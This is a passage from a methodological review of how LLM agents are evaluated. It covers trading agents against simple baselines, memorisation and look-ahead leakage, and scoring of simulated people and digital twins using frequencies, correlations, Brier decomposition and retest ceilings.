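| Random events | Buys after the same number of falls, chosen at random | It picks the right falls |
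| Benchmark agents | Uses decisions from the earlier trading runs | A specialised agent does better than a general one |

The constant baseline buys after every drop, and the random-event control buys after randomly chosen drops at the agent's own rate. Buying after every drop earned 0.94% more over 20 days than the average of the 56 stocks, with no significant alpha. No agent did better by choosing among the drops. A Gemini-based agent judged almost every drop an overreaction and bought after 96% of them, so its average return could hardly differ from the baseline's.

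The stocks performed very differently after their falls. Within 20 trading days, 31% dropped at least another 10%, and 47% regained at least half of what they had lost. A perfect forecaster would have responded very differently from one fall to the next, but the agents either lacked the information to do so or couldn't use it.

Agents trading before earnings announcements were compared with five controls: always buying, following the stock's recent trend, following the reactions of similar companies that had already reported, a logistic regression, and a single-call agent. Always buying earned 0.18% per announcement after costs, nearly all of it in 2020. The agents also mostly bought, and none of them beat the five controls after correction for multiple comparisons. Adding information about similar companies, short selling and insider trades changed little.

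The logistic regression had a higher alpha than the step-by-step agent for every model, with and without company names. The regression used a numerical version of the same inputs, so the agents may have misread some useful information. This evidence would be stronger if the regression's profits were reliably above zero.

### Remembering the outcome

An agent that succeeds on past events may simply remember what happened. Wang gave GPT-5.6 Luna only a company's ticker symbol and the dates, and asked how the stock would react to the company's earnings announcement. The model predicted the direction correctly for 59.2% of announcements before its training cutoff, the date its training data end, and for 53.3% of later ones. A Gemini-based agent that saw company names earned 0.33% per announcement before its cutoff and lost 0.26% per announcement after it.

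The fall from 59.2% to 53.3% is only suggestive. The 56 companies report quarterly and the data end in November 2026, so the later group probably contains fewer than 200 announcements. If so, the standard error of its accuracy is at least 3.5 percentage points, and the true accuracy could be close to 59%. The trading study provides clearer evidence. Wang asked the same model to guess how individual stocks had moved during 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any data. Its guesses had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the real movements. For periods after the model's cutoff, the correlation was 0.25, with an interval that included zero.

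If a model remembers an event, the name and date are enough for it to recall the outcome. An agent that relies on this memory can beat blind and coarse-feature baselines without using any of the news. Swapping the news while keeping the names would expose this, because the agent would still succeed. Another test is to hide names and dates. Wang's blind prompts also rescaled prices so that the model couldn't recognise a stock from its price. The safest test is to use events after the model's cutoff. In both kinds of event from July 2026 onwards, after every model's cutoff, no agent reliably made money.

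A test that leaks future information can produce the same false success. Wang tested a simple rule that buys a stock after good earnings headlines and bets against it after bad ones. When headlines were matched to prices by calendar date, the rule appeared to earn 0.32% per trade, because the test let it trade at the closing price on news published that evening. With correct publication times and trades at the next opening price, it lost 0.07%.

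Memorisation could also explain the scientific agents' results. Akke and colleagues excluded a data set on perovskites, a class of crystals, from their main comparison because the models showed strong signs of having memorised it. Wainrib and colleagues warn that Claude may have been trained on analyses of their public gene data, which would inflate the 20.4 hits it found when given no results. Memorisation can't easily explain why true results raised the total to 29.3 and shuffled ones didn't, since the model had the same training in all three conditions.

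## When reproducing frequencies is the aim: simulated people

An agent that simulates people has to reproduce how often they make each choice, whereas a trading agent gains nothing by copying how often other traders buy. Companies and researchers ask language models to answer surveys or react to prices as a group of real customers would. If 30% of customers would reject a price, about 30% of the simulated customers should reject it too. A simulator that always gave the most common answer would wrongly show every customer accepting the price.

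For a simulator of people, an event is one person facing one question, and the target distribution is over human choices instead of correct actions. Matching the overall frequencies can still be a shortcut.

### Populations, persons and single choices

*Population frequencies* are how often people as a whole choose each option. *Conditional frequencies* are how often a given person would choose each option if the same situation were repeated many times. An *individual choice* is what that person did on one occasion.

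Suppose half of a shop's customers own a car. Each customer without a car chooses home delivery 90% of the time, and each customer with a car chooses it 30% of the time; otherwise they collect the order. The last column shows how often a simulated choice matches the customer's actual choice.

| Simulator | Delivery overall | Without a car | With a car | Matches the actual choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
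| Sampler with the population's frequencies | 60% | 60% | 60% | 52% |
| Simulator that confuses the two groups | 60% | 30% | 90% | 34% |
| Simulator with the right conditional frequencies | 60% | 90% | 30% | 70% |
| Simulator that always picks the likelier option | 50% | 100% | 0% | 80% |

The first three simulators all predict the right number of deliveries, but only one of them could predict what would happen if more customers bought cars. The last simulator predicts individual choices best but gets every frequency wrong. Before choosing a score, an evaluator therefore has to decide whether a simulator is meant to reproduce frequencies, predict the effects of a change, or predict individual choices.

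### Digital twins

*Synthetic Personalities* (2026) defines a *digital twin* as a model built from one person's real answers that has to answer new questions as that person would. *Mind the Gaps* (Dahiya, 2026) compares results from two studies of the same group of Americans. The twins' individual accuracy was 0.717, but on new material their answers had an average correlation of only about 0.20 with those of the real people.

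The first is from Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, who asked 2,058 people about 500 questions. They held back the answers to 88 questions, taken from classic experiments on judgment and a study of prices, and gave a language model the rest. For a yes-or-no question, the twin scored 1 if it matched the person and 0 if it didn't. For other questions, the score was

1 − |twin's answer − person's answer| / range of the scale.

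Answering 6 instead of 5 on a seven-point scale scores 83%. The twins averaged 71.7%, and random guessing scored 59.2%. Some population frequencies were still far off. About 45% of people refused a hypothetical vaccine that carried a 5% risk of death but prevented a flu with a 10% risk, compared with 4% of twins.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) report the correlation in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes. They compared full twins with the same model given only 14 demographic facts about each person (a coarse-feature baseline) and with the model given no information about the person.

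| What the model knew | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Demographic facts only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Accuracy was no lower in the new studies than in the original one, so the contrast between 0.717 and 0.20 comes from the change of measure and doesn't show that twins fail on new material. A model given no information about the person achieved 88% of the full twins' lead in accuracy over random answers, so most of that lead came from predicting how people in general answer. That model's correlation was above zero because some participants saw different versions of a question.

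Correlation measures whether people who gave higher answers also had twins that gave higher answers. A value of 0.197 means that the twins' answers account for about 4% of the differences between people. Peng and colleagues give an example in which correlation improves while accuracy stays the same. Two people with similar demographics rate their lack of control at 2 and 4 out of 7. If the model answers 3 for both, it is one point off each time and doesn't distinguish between them. If it answers 3 and 5, it is still one point off each time but ranks them correctly. The full twins had a higher correlation than twins given only demographics, so they did use the personal answers, but they gained little from them.

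The meaning of a correlation also depends on what it is calculated across. In a 2024 study of over 1,000 people, Park and colleagues reported a much higher correlation, but they calculated it across questions for each person. A simulator that gives the same answers for every person can do well on that measure if everyone agrees strongly with some statements and rejects others.

The twins' answers also varied less than people's for 154 of the 164 outcomes. Peng and colleagues count this as a distortion, which it is if the goal is to reproduce the population. If the goal is to predict each person's answer, the twins' answers should vary less, because a best guess leaves out the part of each answer that nobody could predict. This doesn't explain why the twins' averages differed from the human ones by about a third of a standard deviation.

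### Reacting by the right amount

A server agent passes a sensitivity test if it switches to the right action, but a simulated person also has to react as strongly as people do. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (Hoq and Weninger, 2026) used data from 522 people who rated the accuracy of political headlines from 0 to 10. Some also saw an AI-generated label about each headline's credibility. Three models then received each participant's politics and other traits, the headline and any label.

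People rated headlines that favored their own side 0.50 points higher than headlines that favored the other side. The gap was 0.43 points for GPT-5.2, 0.18 for Gemma 2 and about zero for the small Llama 3.2. Llama hardly used whether a headline favored the simulated person's side, but it reacted far too strongly to the labels. Seeing them accounted for about 17% of the variance in its ratings, compared with 0.3% for people and 0.2% for GPT-5.2. These shares also depend on how much the ratings vary for other reasons, so they show that Llama overreacted but not exactly by how much.

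### Equal frequencies, opposite effects

Simulated people often interact, and then even a perfect match of each person's frequencies is not enough. Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Cascade*, prove this with a game in which two players, here called Ann and Ben, try to make the same choice:

1. In round one, each picks 0 or 1 at random with equal chances.
2. In round two, Ann repeats her first choice.
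3. If Ben hasn't seen Ann's choice, he repeats his own.
4. If Ben has seen it, a human Ben copies it, but a simulated Ben picks the opposite.

When Ann's choice is hidden from Ben, the human pair and the simulated pair each agree in round two 50% of the time. Showing Ben her choice raises agreement to 100% for the humans and lowers it to 0% for the simulation. But in both pairs, each player picks 1 exactly half of the time in each round, whether or not Ben sees Ann's choice, so comparing individual frequencies would show no difference between the humans and the simulation.

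The error appears when the evaluator groups Ben's choices by what he saw. After seeing a 1, the human Ben always picks 1, but the simulated Ben never does. The "situation" in the definition of conditional frequencies must therefore include what other people have done. If the simulation matched the probabilities of all players' joint actions after every possible history, and the environment responded in the same way, every outcome would also have the right probability.

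Zheng and colleagues also tested eight models on 30 classic social experiments. Each model first predicted whether a change, such as a new penalty, would raise or lower an outcome. It then played the participants, and the researchers measured the effect of the change. The score for each task was the share of results in the same direction as in the human studies minus the share in the opposite direction. The best model, GLM-5.3, scored 0.847 for its predictions but 0.453 for its simulations, in which 66% of effects had the right direction and 21% were reversed. All eight models did worse at simulating than at predicting.

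The gap was evidence of a problem with simulation, but it may have more than one cause. The models may have read about these famous experiments in training, which would help their predictions more than their behavior. GLM-5.3's simulation score also ranged from 0.220 to 0.593 depending on the wording of the general instruction to play a role. The researchers attribute the gap to small errors that build up as participants respond to one another. Simulations did worse when more steps separated the change from the outcome, which gives this explanation some support.

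### Collecting a distribution for each situation

An evaluator must know the conditional frequencies to test them directly, but most data sets contain only one answer per person and question. *Rethinking the Evaluation and Optimization of LLM-Based Social Simulation* (Wang, Chen and Wen, 2026) shows how a single answer can mislead. Suppose a customer with a car chose delivery on the day of the survey. A simulator that assigns the true probabilities, 30% to delivery and 70% to collection, gets this case wrong because its top choice is collection. A simulator that assigns 100% to delivery gets it right, although its probabilities are 70 points off.

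This bad luck evens out over many customers, but a simulator that predicts the 30/70 split still gets the same accuracy as one that gives collection a probability of 100%, because both have the same top choice.

The researchers therefore had 193 people each answer 100 survey questions by dividing a set of balls among the options according to how likely they were to choose each one. This produced 19,300 distributions. They trained versions of Qwen3-8B on only the option with the most balls, then tested the models against the full distributions. They measured error as the share of probability that would have to move to another option to make the model's distribution match the person's.

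This error was 57% for the untrained model, 40% after ordinary training on single answers, and 27% with a method that pools similar people's answers to the same question. Pooling everyone who answered the question was clearly worse, again because population frequencies differ from conditional ones. Where people's answers were nearly fixed, pooling had mixed results because it could only blur those answers.

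Dividing balls measures what people say they would do, and they may not know their own habits. Gu and colleagues found a similar problem in models, which could describe a distribution correctly but not sample from it. The test also read the model's probabilities directly, so a simulator that acts over many steps would need a separate check of its behavior.

### Calibration and resolution

Forecasters have long had a score for probabilities that doesn't require anyone to know the true ones. The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy, who later wrote the history of Finley's tornado forecasts, split it into three parts. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition*, writes them as

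Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

To calculate them, the evaluator groups the cases by forecast:

- Reliability = Σ (share of cases in the group) × (how often the event happened in the group − forecast)².
- Resolution = Σ (share of cases in the group) × (how often the event happened in the group − overall frequency)².
- Uncertainty = overall frequency × (1 − overall frequency).

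Despite its name, reliability measures an error, so a perfectly calibrated forecaster scores 0. Resolution is high when the forecasts separate cases in which the event is likely from cases in which it isn't.

Suppose 20 of 100 subscribers cancel. Those who cancel include 12 of the 20 who had complained and 8 of the 80 who had not. Uncertainty is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 for every forecaster.

| Forecast | Reliability (error) | Resolution | Brier score |
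|---|---|---|---|
| 20% for everyone | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |
| 60% if they complained, otherwise 10% | 0 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| 100% if they complained, otherwise 0% | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| "Cancels" for a random 20%, "stays" for the rest | 0.16 | 0 | 0.32 |

Always forecasting 20% is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding whom to call. The overconfident forecaster in the third row has the same total score, so only the split shows that its forecasts contain information about individual subscribers.

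The last row shows the sampler's expected score, which is the worst because each "cancels" counts as a forecast of 100%. An evaluator should therefore run a simulator many times for each person and use the share of "cancels" as the forecast, which would turn the sampler into the forecaster in the first row.

Resolution compares a forecaster with someone who knows only the overall frequency, and Siegert warns that this baseline is often too weak. In an example with European summer temperatures, replacing the long-term average with a forecast based on the previous year almost halved the measured resolution. For a digital twin, the demographic baseline would be a fairer comparison.

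### Scoring behavior against a model of people

In long tasks, an agent's choices can lead it to situations that no human participant faced, so there may be no human record to compare with. Cao, Xie and colleagues (2026) address this in *Mini-Psych-Agent* by training a small neural network on human choices in each of 25 psychological tasks. The network, which they call the human policy, estimates how likely a person would be to take each action after any history. An agent's score is the average log probability that the human policy gives to the agent's actions.

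This seems a natural measure of resemblance, but it also rewards predictability:

expected score = −(entropy of the agent's actions) − (divergence from the human policy).

The divergence is zero only if the agent chooses each action as often as the human policy does. A customer with a car chooses delivery 30% of the time and collection otherwise. A simulator that matches these frequencies has zero divergence and an entropy of 0.88 bits, so it scores −0.88. A simulator that always chooses collection has zero entropy and a divergence of 0.51 bits, so it scores better, at −0.51, even though it never chooses delivery.

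The same thing happened in the experiments. In one task, players see a series of items and say whether each matches the one a set number of steps earlier. Always answering "non-match" scored −0.249, compared with −0.458 for real people. (These scores use natural logarithms, so they are about 0.69 times as large as in bits.) In 17 of the 20 tasks the researchers checked, always taking the best-scoring single action did at least as well as people did.

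Getting better at a task can lower an agent's score. Without memory of earlier items, GPT-5.6 Luna answered "non-match" 96.3% of the time and scored −0.365. With memory, its accuracy, averaged over matches and non-matches, rose from 50% to 78%, but its score fell to −0.472.

Memory usually raised the score across tasks. For DeepSeek and Qwen models, Cao and colleagues could separate the effect of predictability from that of divergence from the human policy. Greater predictability accounted for 76% to 95% of the gain in three of the four memory designs. In the fourth, which retrieved similar past situations, divergence from the human policy increased.

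The divergence is the better measure for this purpose, but it requires the agent's action probabilities, which GPT-5.6 Luna's interface did not provide. Another solution is to score the simulator's probabilities on choices that real people made. The logarithm then rewards the true probabilities, as the Brier score does, and heavily penalizes a simulator that puts nearly all its probability on one option when a person picks another.

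### The ceiling set by human inconsistency

A simulator's low accuracy on individuals may be partly due to people's own inconsistency, since they don't always give the same answer twice. A customer who chooses delivery 60% of the time, for example, is hard for anyone to predict. Researchers can measure how inconsistent people are by asking them the same questions again.

Toubia and colleagues asked people the 88 held-out questions again at least two weeks later. People's answers showed 81.7% agreement with their earlier ones, on the same scale on which the twins had scored 71.7%. Human inconsistency therefore doesn't explain the 10-point gap. The researchers divide the two figures and report that the twins reached about 88% of human consistency. That 88% is less impressive than it sounds, because random guessing reaches 72% by the same calculation. The twins covered about 56% of the distance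 between random guessing and the retest.

The retest didn't include Peng and colleagues' 164 new outcomes, so the maximum possible correlation for those outcomes is less certain. If an answer is a stable tendency plus random noise, as is usually assumed, the maximum is the square root of the correlation between people's first and second answers to the same question. The maximum would be 0.20 only if those answers correlated at 0.04, which is implausible for most survey questions.

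A simulator can also score higher than a retest. The shop's customers would match their own earlier choices 70% of the time, but the simulator that always picks the likelier option matches them 80% of the time. Retest agreement is the accuracy of a simulator that varies exactly as people do. To find the limit for predicting single choices, researchers would need enough repetitions to estimate each person's probabilities. Wang, Chen and Wen calculate that the number needed to rank simulators reliably grows at least as fast as K²ˢ, where K is the number of options and s runs from 0 for a fixed answer to 1 for a completely random one. With five options, this factor is 25 times as large for a completely random answer as for a fixed one, so the questions on which people are least consistent need the most repetitions.
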